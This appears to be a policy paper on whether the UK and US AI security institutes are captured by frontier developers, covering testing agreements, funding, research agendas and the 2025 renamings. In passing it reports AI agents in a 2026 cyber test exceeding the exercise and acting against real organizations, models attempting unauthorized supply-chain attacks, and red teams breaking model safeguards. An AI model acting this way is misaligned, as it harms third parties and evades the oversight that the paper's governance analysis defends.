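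Google's conduct the next spring shows that a promise of early access did not guarantee it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and soon offered it to hundreds of millions of free users. Its first safety document for the model came 22 days after the release and had little detail. A fuller version on April 28 mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google confirmed only when TIME pressed it that the British institute was one of the testers and had received the model only after the release.

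Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its international pledges. Google replied that it was meeting them and that its models went through rigorous checks "including by UK AISI". The statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have thought the government had checked the model before its public release. The institute did not visibly penalise Google, and it signed an expanded research agreement with Google DeepMind that December. Ministers also did not want to change the voluntary arrangement. When an MP asked in October 2025 about making pre-release tests compulsory, the minister answered that the institute worked "in voluntary collaboration" with developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

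In May 2026, the American center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers often supplied versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. The new agreements also support testing in classified settings, and experts from other parts of government may take part. The British institute announced its own partnership with Microsoft the same day.

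The center had also renegotiated its older partnerships. A spokesperson told Axios that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). In 2024 NIST had described the agreements' purpose as research on capabilities and safety risks, but in 2026 it wrote of national security and of understanding "the state of international AI competition". NIST attributed the changes to directives from the commerce secretary and the president's AI Action Plan, so the government appears to have asked for the new terms, though the companies may have been happy to accept them.

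The parties have announced the following about each arrangement. A dash means that they did not mention the point.

| Arrangement | Access before release | Reduced safeguards | Inside information | Tester's right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British commitments, 2023 | Promised | – | – | – |
| American agreements, 2024 | Yes, for major new models | – | – | – |
| British work with Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | For some models | – | Non-public tools, safeguard details | – |
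| American agreements, 2026 | Yes | Often supplied | – | – |

The last column, which matters most for capture, is empty. A developer might have a veto over publication, a right to read drafts, or no say at all. A right to read drafts would be reasonable, since a report could reveal a trade secret or an unrepaired vulnerability, but it would also let the company argue privately over the wording. The institutes could show how much say each developer has by publishing one clause of each agreement.

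### Money for the Alignment Project

Developers also give money to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the British institute runs. The fund pays outside researchers to work on making AI systems do what people intend. It started in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, charities and companies. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, supplied computing resources.

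In February 2026 the fund grew by £12 million to £27 million. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, OpenAI gave £5.6 million, 21 percent of the total and almost half of the new money. Microsoft joined at the same time, but the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives no figure for its share. OpenAI's gift equals about 8 percent of the institute's £66 million annual budget, but the money goes to outside researchers and does not pay for tests of OpenAI's models.

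OpenAI's grant carried no publicly known condition that would let the company choose projects. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the grant would not influence the selection process and would only increase the number of "already-vetted" projects that the fund could afford. A nonprofit, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer the grant. The institute received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects won funding. If OpenAI's money arrived after most of this work, as the company's account implies, it could have affected how many projects won but would have had little effect on which ones were chosen.

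The fund's advisers are a more likely channel for influence, because AISI expects them to guide its "direction and research focus". Two of the seven have had ties to developers. Sydney Levine has worked as a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind, and Transformer identified Zico Kolter as a member of OpenAI's board when the fund began. The government listed Kolter only as a Carnegie Mellon professor in its press release about OpenAI's donation, where the other position was surely relevant. The board also has independent members, including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent critic of the companies. (Bengio has a conflict of a different kind, because his nonprofit LawZero won one of the grants.)

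OpenAI also said that developers are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers can explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. The fund's grants in mathematics, economics and cognitive science fit this division. Such research may be valuable, but it will rarely produce an embarrassing finding about OpenAI's products. The choice of grants can't fairly be attributed to OpenAI, which joined seven months after the fund began, though Anthropic was among the original backers.

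The government promised a second round of grants for summer 2026. The fund's website, AISI's *The Alignment Project*, now describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely and gives no reason. The institute has not built a large permanent program that would collapse if a developer stopped paying.

### A decision about an unwelcome finding

Access is worth more to the institutes than these donations. To see how it could silence them, suppose an institute has found something that a developer would rather keep quiet. Let *B* be the benefit of publishing the finding, *V* the value of future access to models, and *q* the amount by which publication raises the chance of losing that access. The expected cost of publishing is *qV*, so an institute that weighs the two will publish only if

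*B* > *qV*

The following numbers are illustrative. If *B* = 10 and *V* = 100, the break-even chance is 10/100, or 10 percent. At that point the expected loss equals the benefit, and the institute stays silent about a real fault even though the developer would probably have done nothing. The developer does not need to threaten anyone, because staff who suspect a one-in-ten chance of trouble will reach the same decision by themselves.

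Silence of this kind is not always capture. If *V* measures the public benefit of future tests, and those tests will catch ten faults as bad as this one, keeping quiet once may be the right choice. Silence is harder to defend if the institute is protecting its prestige, or its standing with ministers who want good relations with the companies.

*V* also depends on whether the institute will publish what it finds later. An institute that always waits for a more important finding therefore overestimates *V*. Suppose half of the 100 would come from publishing unwelcome findings in later years. An institute that applies the same rule every year will never publish them, so its future access is worth only 50, and the chance needed to silence it rises to 20 percent. Private warnings to the developer would recover some of the lost value if the developer acted on them.

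The risk also depends on the number of developers. If the 100 is spread evenly over five companies and only the offended one would withdraw, the institute risks losing 20, and it should publish unless the chance of withdrawal is at least 50 percent. Dependence is therefore worst when one or two companies have most of the models worth testing, or when several would leave together.

Company money changes the result much less. If the offended developer would also cancel donations worth another 10, *V* becomes 110 and the break-even chance falls from 10 to about 9 percent.

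The institute can also publish its findings without naming the developer. Suppose that a full report would do 10 units of good, losing access would do 100 units of harm, and naming the developer carries a 15 percent chance of losing access. The full report then has a net value of 10 − 15 = −5. An anonymous version might do only 6 units of good but carry a 2 percent chance of losing access, for a net value of 6 − 2 = 4, so the institute would publish that version. A dependent institute may therefore leave details out of its findings more often than it withholds them entirely. The result would look much like the British trends report, though that report may have left out names only to avoid helping attackers.

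### What the British institute has published

The British institute has several times published damaging results about named models from companies whose next model it wanted to test, though some results were much more unwelcome than others. This suggests that it does not generally behave like the frightened institute in this example.

The institute's six-day report on Mythos confirmed a danger that Anthropic was already advertising, so *q* was close to zero and the speed is little evidence of courage. Mythos solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, though no model could solve any of them before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute added a qualification that Anthropic had less reason to want: its simulations had no active defenders, so it could not say whether Mythos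 could attack a well-protected system. The institute kept its access after publishing. A month later it had tested a newer version, which completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

The institute's findings on GPT-5.5 were less favourable to the developer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards released with the model as the company's strongest set. In six hours, the institute's red team developed a single technique that defeated them on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. This is the version problem that the Ada Lovelace Institute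 described. A tester that wanted to please OpenAI could have reported only that the company had responded to the finding, so the admission that the repair could not be checked is good evidence against information capture.

Developers seem to tolerate such findings, since they credit some of them to the British institute in the system cards they publish with new models. A company that publishes such a finding is unlikely to punish the tester for it, perhaps because it can report the fix alongside the fault. So *q* is probably low for faults that a developer can fix.

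Problems with how a model tends to behave are harder for its developer to fix and to present favorably. On September 28, 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The report came seven months after OpenAI's £5.6 million donation, and it is the best single piece of evidence that neither money nor access had silenced the institute, at least about OpenAI.

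The other important case embarrassed the institute as well. In a cyber test that began on July 25, 2026, AI agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organizations. OpenAI reports that the institute informed it on August 3 and had identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another lab's models. The institute disclosed the incident publicly, although its own containment had failed. In October it followed up with an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorized supply-chain attack.

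By then Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. That makes the October analysis somewhat weaker evidence of independence, because an institute that has just lost access has less to lose by publishing. But the institute presumably wanted the access back, and publishing an analysis of Mythos 5's misconduct seemed unlikely to help.

Anthropic made its decision in September, only weeks after the incident. It may have been irritated by the disclosure, or reasonably worried about giving a stronger model to a laboratory that had failed to contain an earlier one. The timing is consistent with both explanations but doesn't establish either. The institute still cannot treat *q* as zero, since a developer that had cooperated for years was able to withhold a model.

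### The results nobody can see

The institute has run many more tests than it has published findings on. In early 2026, Raconteur counted only two detailed British evaluations of named models, the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 from 2024. It contrasted them with an exercise on 22 anonymous models, in which 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards produced more than 62,000 harmful responses. The count leaves out a November 2025 post about the behavior of three named Claude models. Even so, most of the 30 or more models the institute had tested by then had no detailed public report naming them. Named results became more common during 2026.

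The public knows less about the American center's 40-odd evaluations, and in June 2026 the administration ordered the center to pause its public reports. Its published work includes assessments of DeepSeek and, with the British institute, of Kimi K3, which trailed the leading American models at hacking. Both are Chinese, so unfavorable reports on them did not risk the center's access to American developers.

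Outsiders cannot work out from published results what is missing, as an invented example shows. One institute runs 40 tests, of which 30 give results the developers like and 10 give results they dislike. It publishes 12 of the welcome results (40 percent) and one of the unwelcome ones (10 percent). Another institute runs 39 tests, gets 36 welcome results and three unwelcome ones, and publishes a third of each. Readers see 12 welcome results and one unwelcome result in both cases, although only the first institute published a larger share of its welcome results.

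The GPT-6 Astra report proves that the British institute was willing to publish that finding, but no number of such reports can rule out that it withheld a worse one. If findings are missing, the published record cannot show whether the institute withheld them out of deference to developers or to keep information about weapons and unrepaired faults secret.

The MPs who complained in 2024 asked for information that would have helped with this. They wanted the government to list every model the institute had tested before release, summarize the findings, and disclose whether the developer had made changes or refused any that the institute requested. The government could publish most of that without explaining how to build a weapon.

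### The European right to inspect

The European AI Office can seek access to a model without a voluntary agreement with its developer. Since August 2026, Article 92 of the AI Act has let the Commission request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine, which could reach €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion.

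In the decision model, a legal right of this kind reduces *q*, because a provider cannot lawfully retaliate against a damaging report by withholding what the law requires it to hand over. But companies can still be more or less helpful than the law demands. Suppose the law secures 80 of the 100 units of future access, and the other 20, such as early conversations with engineers or unprompted warnings about a strange result, depend on goodwill. A finding worth 10 is then safe to publish unless the chance of losing that goodwill reaches 50 percent. The pressure to stay quiet is much weaker, but some remains.

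Voluntary access can also cover models that legal access does not. The Act applies mainly to models on the European market, whereas a developer can show a friendly institute any model, released or not. In April 2026, four months before the Commission's powers began, the British institute was testing Mythos while no EU body had access to it. A company that keeps its most dangerous model off the market might still show it to a laboratory it trusts but resist showing it to a regulator that can fine it.

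The harder problem is knowing what to demand. An official who has never trained a large model may not know which internal test results exist, or may not notice that a developer has answered a question narrowly. The fine for an incomplete answer is useful only if somebody can tell that the answer is incomplete. The AI Office has to recruit people who can do this from the same small field as the British institute.

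Appointing outside experts solves part of this. Hurel and colleagues describe a small group of specialist evaluators, such as Apollo Research, METR and Irregular, that developers increasingly rely on for their own tests. The law would help an evaluator working for the Commission get access for that one job, but the evaluator would still depend on developers' goodwill for its other work. The contractor would then make the calculation about *qV* instead of the regulator, and the public would find it harder to see.

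The companies also still do much of the routine testing. The Act makes providers of the riskiest models responsible for evaluating them, and the Commission's voluntary code of practice commits signatories to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". That includes, where appropriate, access to the model's internal components and to versions without safeguards. These are almost exactly the things the British and American agreements leave vague. But Hurel and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what "sufficient" means, and the people best able to define it technically are the developers and the evaluators who work with them. If a regulator accepted their definition without the knowledge to question it, its legal right to access would cover only what the industry considered enough.

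## Interviews, news coding and research agendas as evidence of shared assumptions

An official who accepts a developer's idea of "sufficient" access may have no alternative, or may sincerely agree with it. Sincere agreement is harder to detect than dependence because it leaves no record such as a contract or job offer. No published survey appears to have asked staff at the British institute or the American center how they see the industry, as Veltrop and de Haan asked Dutch financial supervisors.

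Researchers have interviewed policy experts, coded news stories and counted the sources in comments to regulators, which means they have studied the debate around the institutes rather than the institutes themselves. The institutes' own priorities are more direct evidence of shared assumptions, because anyone can compare them with the dangers that developers choose to test for.

### What policy experts saw in early 2024

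Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, listed 15 ways companies can influence policy, from campaign donations to friendships, and asked experts which mattered in American AI policy. Wei interviewed 17 people in January and February 2024: a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and other researchers, and ten people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe.

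Agenda-setting, which means steering what officials discuss and how they frame it, came up in 15 interviews, more than any other mechanism. Interviewees described companies warning that regulation would make America lose an "AI arms race" with China, and running workshops on which harms officials should worry about. An AI ethics researcher complained that the attention given to text and image generators let companies avoid questions about policing, surveillance and military use. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academics in ten, and companies' control of information in nine. Flooding officials with documents, which Wagner described, came up in only one.

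No interviewee suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry, as Kwak thought bank supervisors had identified with finance. This is the finding most relevant to cognitive capture, and it is some evidence against it, but the experts had hardly any AI regulators to describe because both institutes were only a few months old. None of the interviewees worked at either institute, and outsiders can't easily see whom an official identifies with. Even if the 17 had been a random sample of experts, their silence would be compatible with about 16 percent of experts thinking that regulators do identify with the industry, because a sample of 17 would then include none of those experts about 5 percent of the time (0.84<sup>17</sup> ≈ 0.05).

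Status came up in seven interviews. Executives who opposed regulation dismissed outside experts as out of date and said that the "builders" who really understood AI were not afraid of it. Some politicians wanted to be close to a famous chief executive. Testers who can run a model themselves should be harder to impress with slogans, though they may admire the people who built it more than a politician would.

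One comment suggests how an industry could shape expert opinion without changing anybody's mind. Companies can support people whose sincere beliefs already suit them, for example by endowing their professorships or inviting them onto advisory boards. If an institute then hired the best-known researchers in the field, its staff would reflect the industry's choices about whom to support. Interviews with those researchers would not reveal this influence, because they would sincerely believe what they said.

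Another interviewee said that companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. A government laboratory partly solves this problem because it can produce its own statistics. But it may also make the problem worse by focusing debate on test scores, which leaves little room for people who want to ask whether anyone should build the product.

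Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured. They were mainly worried about weak rules or no rules, and only three discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors. One said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues sorted 27 mechanisms of capture into five categories and counted 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection of stories about regulation and industry narratives that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

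The revolving door appeared in 24 percent of the forum articles (six) but 5 percent of the Reuters stories (four), and lobbying appeared in 40 percent and 3 percent, respectively. People who study capture tend to share articles about it, which probably explains much of the gap. The combined rate for the revolving door, 10 percent, depends on there being three times as many Reuters stories as forum articles; an even split would have made it about 15 percent.

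Two members of the team annotated each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for the other 35. Exact agreement is hard to reach with 27 mechanisms to choose from. The annotators then discussed their differences and dropped labels they could not agree on. But given the 35 complete mismatches, another team could easily get quite different totals from the same definitions.

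Birhane and colleagues found at least one mechanism in all but 11 of the Reuters stories. This is less surprising given their broad definitions, which include hyping a product, complaining about unfair rules and breaking copyright or privacy law. A company that breaks these laws hasn't necessarily influenced an official.

The mechanism closest to cognitive capture is "government adopting industry framing", which covers officials who repeat industry positions and give less weight to others. It appeared most often alongside arguments about competitiveness. However, a minister can want economic growth without having got the idea from a technology company, and news stories rarely include enough information about where a minister's views came from to attribute the framing to industry. Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and say it cannot establish a causal link between the mechanisms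 and regulatory outcomes.

### What companies put on the record

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzed six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The witnesses overwhelmingly represented technology companies, and their stories about AI's future made some forms of regulation seem natural and others infeasible or even anti-American. Senators' assumptions matter because they control the American center's budget, but senators do not test models themselves.

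The comments that companies send to federal agencies bear more directly on information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with nearly ten for a university comment of the same length and more than nine for one from a civil society group. We would not expect this pattern if companies were trying to overwhelm agencies with technical material. The paper found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

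The method may have missed some of what Wagner had in mind, because Tran and colleagues removed appended reports before they counted. A comment with few citations can also be influential if it comes from the only company that has the data. Still, the result makes flooding a less likely way to influence AI policy. Private meetings, withheld information and shared assumptions remain possible ways, and public comments provide little evidence about them.

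### Which risks appear on both lists

Developers' safety frameworks set out which dangerous abilities a company will test its models for. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, explain that these frameworks rely on if-then commitments, in which the company commits to adding certain protections if tests find that a model has reached a given level of ability.

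Britain's AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda* in May 2025, three months after changing its name. The agenda has six domains, which the table compares with the three frameworks as they stood at the end of 2025.

| Risk | British agenda | Developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| AI acting outside human control | Yes | Yes |
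| Persuasion and manipulation | Yes | Google DeepMind only |
| Other criminal uses | Yes | No |
| Wider effects on society and the economy | Yes | No |
| Bias and discrimination | Not a listed domain | No |
| Jobs and working conditions | Not a listed domain | No |
| Market power | Not a listed domain | No |

The lists overlap on the most catastrophic risks, but the British one is longer. Companies may still address a risk marked "no" in the last column, because the frameworks cover only severe dangers and developers deal with matters such as fraud in their usage policies.

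OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, a few weeks before the UK's AI Security Institute listed "human influence" as a priority. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. The institute has also run randomized trials on whether people become emotionally dependent on AI, which none of the three developers' frameworks covered. It would probably not have run these trials if it had simply copied developers' ideas of what was dangerous.

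The omissions are harder to interpret. When the British government renamed its institute, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) describes the change as a stronger focus on security and a mission refined toward the most serious risks. In the United States, NIST rewrote its research agreement with the American institute's outside partners in March 2025, three months before that institute was renamed. NIST removed mentions of AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, but asked partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Bias therefore stayed on the American agenda, but in a sense that the previous administration's fairness researchers were unlikely to have chosen.

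Some of the gaps are in areas that other public bodies already cover. Britain has a competition authority, a data protection regulator and an equality commission, and a new laboratory with about 100 technical staff has good reason not to duplicate their work. The absence of market power from its list is therefore very weak evidence of capture.

The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, kept working on the risk of losing control of AI after it was renamed, and in this area its vocabulary seems to have changed more than its research. Its alignment team wrote in *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, posted on an online forum for AI safety researchers, that no known technical safeguard would remain reliable once AI surpasses artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level ability in all areas. The institute's *Our priority research areas* addresses the same concern, describing the goal as preventing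 AI from threatening "our collective security". After the renaming, Hogarth still called alignment and human oversight key open questions in "technical AI safety", according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

### Influence from developers

Developers have had plenty of opportunity to shape the British list. The institute hires from their laboratories and describes itself as an "independent technical partner to labs". Its autonomous systems team talks regularly with companies and learns from them which controls they have or expect to have.

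The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* cited the American AI safety institute's testing agreements with developers as evidence that the government had been persuaded to regulate "in lockstep with" industry-centered expertise. But any testing body needs access to models, whoever has shaped its ideas. The agreements show that the government wanted to run tests, but not why it wanted to run those particular ones.

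In a more careful argument, Yew and Judge compare company safety work to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a larger fire will have no fuel when it arrives. If companies already run scientific-looking tests and promise to act on the results, lawmakers may feel less need to write rules. Government institutes make the tests look more scientific by taking part in them. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive cited the immaturity of evaluation science as a reason for California not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early".

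That science was immature. The British institute has a line of research on how to measure AI systems properly, which it would not need if the methods were settled. Anthropic's statement was therefore both accurate and convenient. Yew and Judge accept that the tests may give real protection. Their argument does not require any official to think like a developer, so it could be correct about the effect on legislation without being evidence of cognitive capture.

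### A common origin in the AI safety community

Testers and developers might also agree because they learned from the same people. The AI safety community is a network of researchers, nonprofits and donors, many of whom worried about losing control of advanced AI before today's frontier developers existed. Some of them later founded or joined those companies, and others went into government, as the careers of Christiano and Leung illustrate.

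Its donors have supported people on both sides. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, has paid for much of the independent research on catastrophic AI risk. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and has funded the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Leung co-founded. Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's founders, wrote the 2024 paper on if-then commitments that Yew and Judge cite. A government tester and a company's safety researcher could easily have read the same papers, or received grants from the same foundation, before either dealt with the other's employer.

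The AI Security Institute clearly recruits from this community. In a September 2026 job advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*, it tells applicants that governments are critical for "advanced AI going well". The phrase sounds more typical of AI safety circles than of the British civil service, although employers naturally use the language of the people they hope to hire.

If the community is the main source of the shared assumptions, the term "regulatory capture" fits them poorly, because capture requires influence by the industry. An institute could be biased toward the community's favorite risks even if no company had ever spoken to it. But the community's influence is now harder to separate from the industry's, because developers employ many of the community's members and can decide whose research gets computing power. Critics of the industry have similar connections. One of Wei's interviewees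 asked a small group at an AI ethics conference, all very critical of corporate influence, whether they had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, blames the safety movement more than the companies. It uses the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", named after the two groups that gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers made money from them. R Street considers AI safety advocates the Baptists. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, also warns that powerful organizations could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench incumbents.

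These warnings are about binding rules, whereas Yew and Judge worry that safety testing will prevent such rules. Both could be right at different times. Voluntary tests might delay a law for several years, and the law that eventually passed might copy the tests that the largest developers already ran. A former congressional staffer told Wei that big companies may want such a law, since it would cost them little and force their competitors to catch up.

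Donors other than companies can also influence research, and critics of the safety movement are right to ask about them. The same question applies to the critics. Birhane's laboratory has grants from the MacArthur Foundation, Luminate and the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative, among others. But foundations generally fund people who already share their concerns, so a grant is poor evidence that the money produced the recipient's opinion.

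### The outlook of the security agencies

A third possible source of shared assumptions is the part of government that handles intelligence, defence and crime. The British institute develops its cyberattack scenarios with the National Cyber Security Centre and its understanding of criminal misuse with the Home Office, national security officials and the police. It also works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Its previous director, Beaumont, came from GCHQ.

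This accounts for parts of the agenda that the other explanations do not. Developers' frameworks leave out ordinary crime, and the AI safety community has never shown much interest in embezzlement. Yet one of the institute's published examples tests whether models will explain how to embezzle from an employer without getting caught. The institute was also exploring ways to combat AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

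On weapons, governments may even have influenced the companies. Officials were grouping chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together long before anyone trained a large language model, and developers later used this government terminology to organize their frameworks. An observer who noticed the overlap in 2025 could easily have concluded, wrongly, that governments had taken the categories from the companies.

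Security agencies have blind spots too. The British list covers misuse only by criminals, hostile hackers and other people the state opposes, and no domain covers misuse by the state itself, such as mass surveillance or unlawful use by the police. The institute says it cannot publish its full research objectives, so it may have studied some of this in private. But the omission is what one would expect if security officials had helped choose the risks, and it matches the complaint Wei heard about attention moving away from policing and military uses.

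### The case that the overlap reflects the evidence

Defenders argue that cyberattacks and biological weapons are on both lists because they are dangerous. In the British institute's research, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A developer and a government could each look at that result and decide to keep testing without either influencing the other.

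The institute has also published reassuring findings on the subject that most worries the AI safety community. Success rates on its tests of self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers, rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. But the institute also reported that, as of late 2025, it had seen no evidence of models trying to do this spontaneously, which it could have left out if it wanted only to confirm the community's fears.

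Evidence accumulates where people look for it. An institute with a team on biology and none on discrimination will learn more about biological risks than about discrimination. Researchers had also documented bias in AI systems long before 2023, so a lack of evidence can't explain why bias is missing from the institute's agenda. The institute's stated criteria are a better explanation. It gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make much worse, and that suit a government laboratory. Hiring discrimination fits the second criterion poorly, because even a simple program can discriminate.

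Those criteria are reasonable, but someone had to decide on them. A test can measure how much a model helps with a virus, but not whether a disaster that may never happen deserves more attention than unfair treatment that happens every day. Shared assumptions would have the most influence on that judgment, though reasonable people also disagree about it for reasons unrelated to the industry.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

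Differences between the lists are more useful than the overlap for deciding between these explanations. All of the explanations predict agreement on cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that agreement is almost useless as evidence. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose someone thinks it equally likely that developers did or did not shape the British agenda. If cyberattacks had a 95 percent chance of being listed either way, finding them there leaves the odds unchanged. Now suppose persuasion had a 40 percent chance of being listed if developers shaped the agenda, since OpenAI had just dropped it, and an 80 percent chance if they did not. Finding it on the list makes the odds two to one that developers did not shape the agenda.

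Industry influence would also look more likely if new risks regularly appeared in developers' frameworks a few months before they appeared on the institute's agenda. But Irving's research on AI control began before developers had such defenses, which suggests influence from the AI safety community more than from the companies, although this is only one example.

Comparing testers with different backgrounds could show whether they share the companies' priorities because of industry influence or because both groups' priorities have a common origin. Some testers belonged to the AI safety community but never worked for a developer. If they rank the risks the same way as former company employees, working for a developer probably did not create the ranking. Working for a developer probably did create it if only the former employees share the companies' priorities. Testers from the intelligence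 agencies would provide a third comparison.

An experiment would give better evidence than a comparison of backgrounds. Researchers could show testers short findings about AI risks and randomly vary whether each seems to come from a developer, a university, a safety nonprofit or a security agency. If testers found the same claims more convincing under a developer's name, that would show the unequal trust that cognitive capture requires. Because each person would judge findings from several sources, the sample could be much smaller than in an ordinary survey. By a standard calculation, 100 testers would be enough to detect an average difference between two sources of about 0.3 standard deviations. With the American center's staff of around thirty, the difference would have to be about half a standard deviation to be detected.

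Outsiders could do a similar analysis of citations without needing anyone's permission. Tran and colleagues mention research by Furnas and colleagues which found that, of the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks, only 5 percent were cited by both political sides. The same method could compare the institutes' reports with papers by developers, safety nonprofits, security researchers and critics such as Birhane. Heavy use of company research would not prove deference, since companies do much of the best work on their own models. But if the institutes hardly ever cited the critics, even on subjects where the critics had data, that would be hard to explain by a shortage of evidence.

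The most useful document would be a list of the risks each institute considered and rejected, with the reasons and the organizations it consulted. The British agenda gives general criteria and the topics chosen. It does not record whether anyone proposed a team on discrimination, surveillance or working conditions, or who argued against it.

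## The redirection of the American and British institutes as a test

In 2025 the British and American governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names and tied them more closely to national security. The American government also wanted its institute to help industry compete. A captured institute might well end up with such aims, but so might an independent one whose government had changed its priorities. The order of events, and who gave which instructions, can help show whether capture or a change in government policy was responsible.

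### Four explanations

The boldest claim is that capture caused the change. On this view, developers supplied the institutes' staff and controlled their access to models, and this influence pushed the institutes toward a purpose that suited the industry.

A more modest claim is that politicians made the decision but met little resistance, because institutes that depended on developers had no legal powers and few allies. Alternatively, politics alone may explain the change, since leaders who disliked regulation and worried about China might have redirected the institutes no matter who worked there. Ties to developers may also have harmed the institutes by creating enemies for them in government.

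Some of these explanations are compatible. The White House could have resented the American center's connections to Anthropic and also found the center easy to push aside. But if politics alone explains the change, neither capture nor weak resistance made a difference. Capture moves decisions toward the industry's interests, so hostility toward a developer isn't capture.

The charge against the institutes is that the industry influenced them through their own staff and their reliance on developers. Companies can also lobby a president directly. If a chief executive had persuaded the White House to weaken the center, the industry would be to blame, but the center's hiring and access agreements would not have been the cause.

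### How process tracing works

Political scientists use process tracing to explain single events, where there are no other cases to average across. They work out what traces each explanation should have left, such as memos, meetings or a particular order of dates, and then look for them. In the 1990s the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted such evidence by how much finding it strengthens a claim and how much failing to find it weakens the claim.

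A claim must pass a "hoop test" to remain plausible. For example, a murder suspect must have been in town on the day of the murder. Having been abroad clears the suspect, but being in town proves very little, because thousands of other people were there too. A "smoking gun" nearly proves a claim, but its absence barely weakens the claim, since the police rarely find a murderer holding the weapon.

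Finding no company request for the American renaming would be stronger evidence against developer influence than finding one would be for it. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that if developers caused the renaming, a thorough search would have a 95 percent chance of finding that a company had asked for something like it beforehand. Companies ask governments for things constantly, so suppose the chance is 50 percent even if developers had no effect. Finding a request then multiplies the odds that developers were responsible by 95/50, or 1.9. Finding none multiplies those odds by 5/50, or 0.1.

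Now suppose someone searches for a company email containing sentences that later appeared in the official announcement. The chance of finding one might be 10 percent if developers caused the renaming and 0.2 percent if they did not. Finding one would multiply the odds that developers caused the renaming by 50, but not finding one would lower those odds by only about 10 percent (a factor of 90/99.8).

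These numbers hold only if somebody has searched the government's files. Most of the public evidence consists of official statements and press reports, many of them based on unnamed sources. If a request had only a 40 percent chance of reaching the press when it mattered and a 20 percent chance when it did not, hearing of none would multiply the odds of the causal claim by 60/80, or 0.75. The claim would be a little less likely but still plausible.

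### The sequence of events

| Date | Country | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Britain | AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute | Technology secretary |
| March 2025 | US | NIST dismisses 73 staff; new instructions to research partners drop "AI safety" | Trump administration, NIST |
| June 2025 | US | AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | Commerce secretary |
| April 2026 | US | Commerce picks Collin Burns as director, then replaces him with Chris Fall | Commerce Department, White House |
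| May 2026 | US | Center signs testing agreements with three more developers | Commerce Department |
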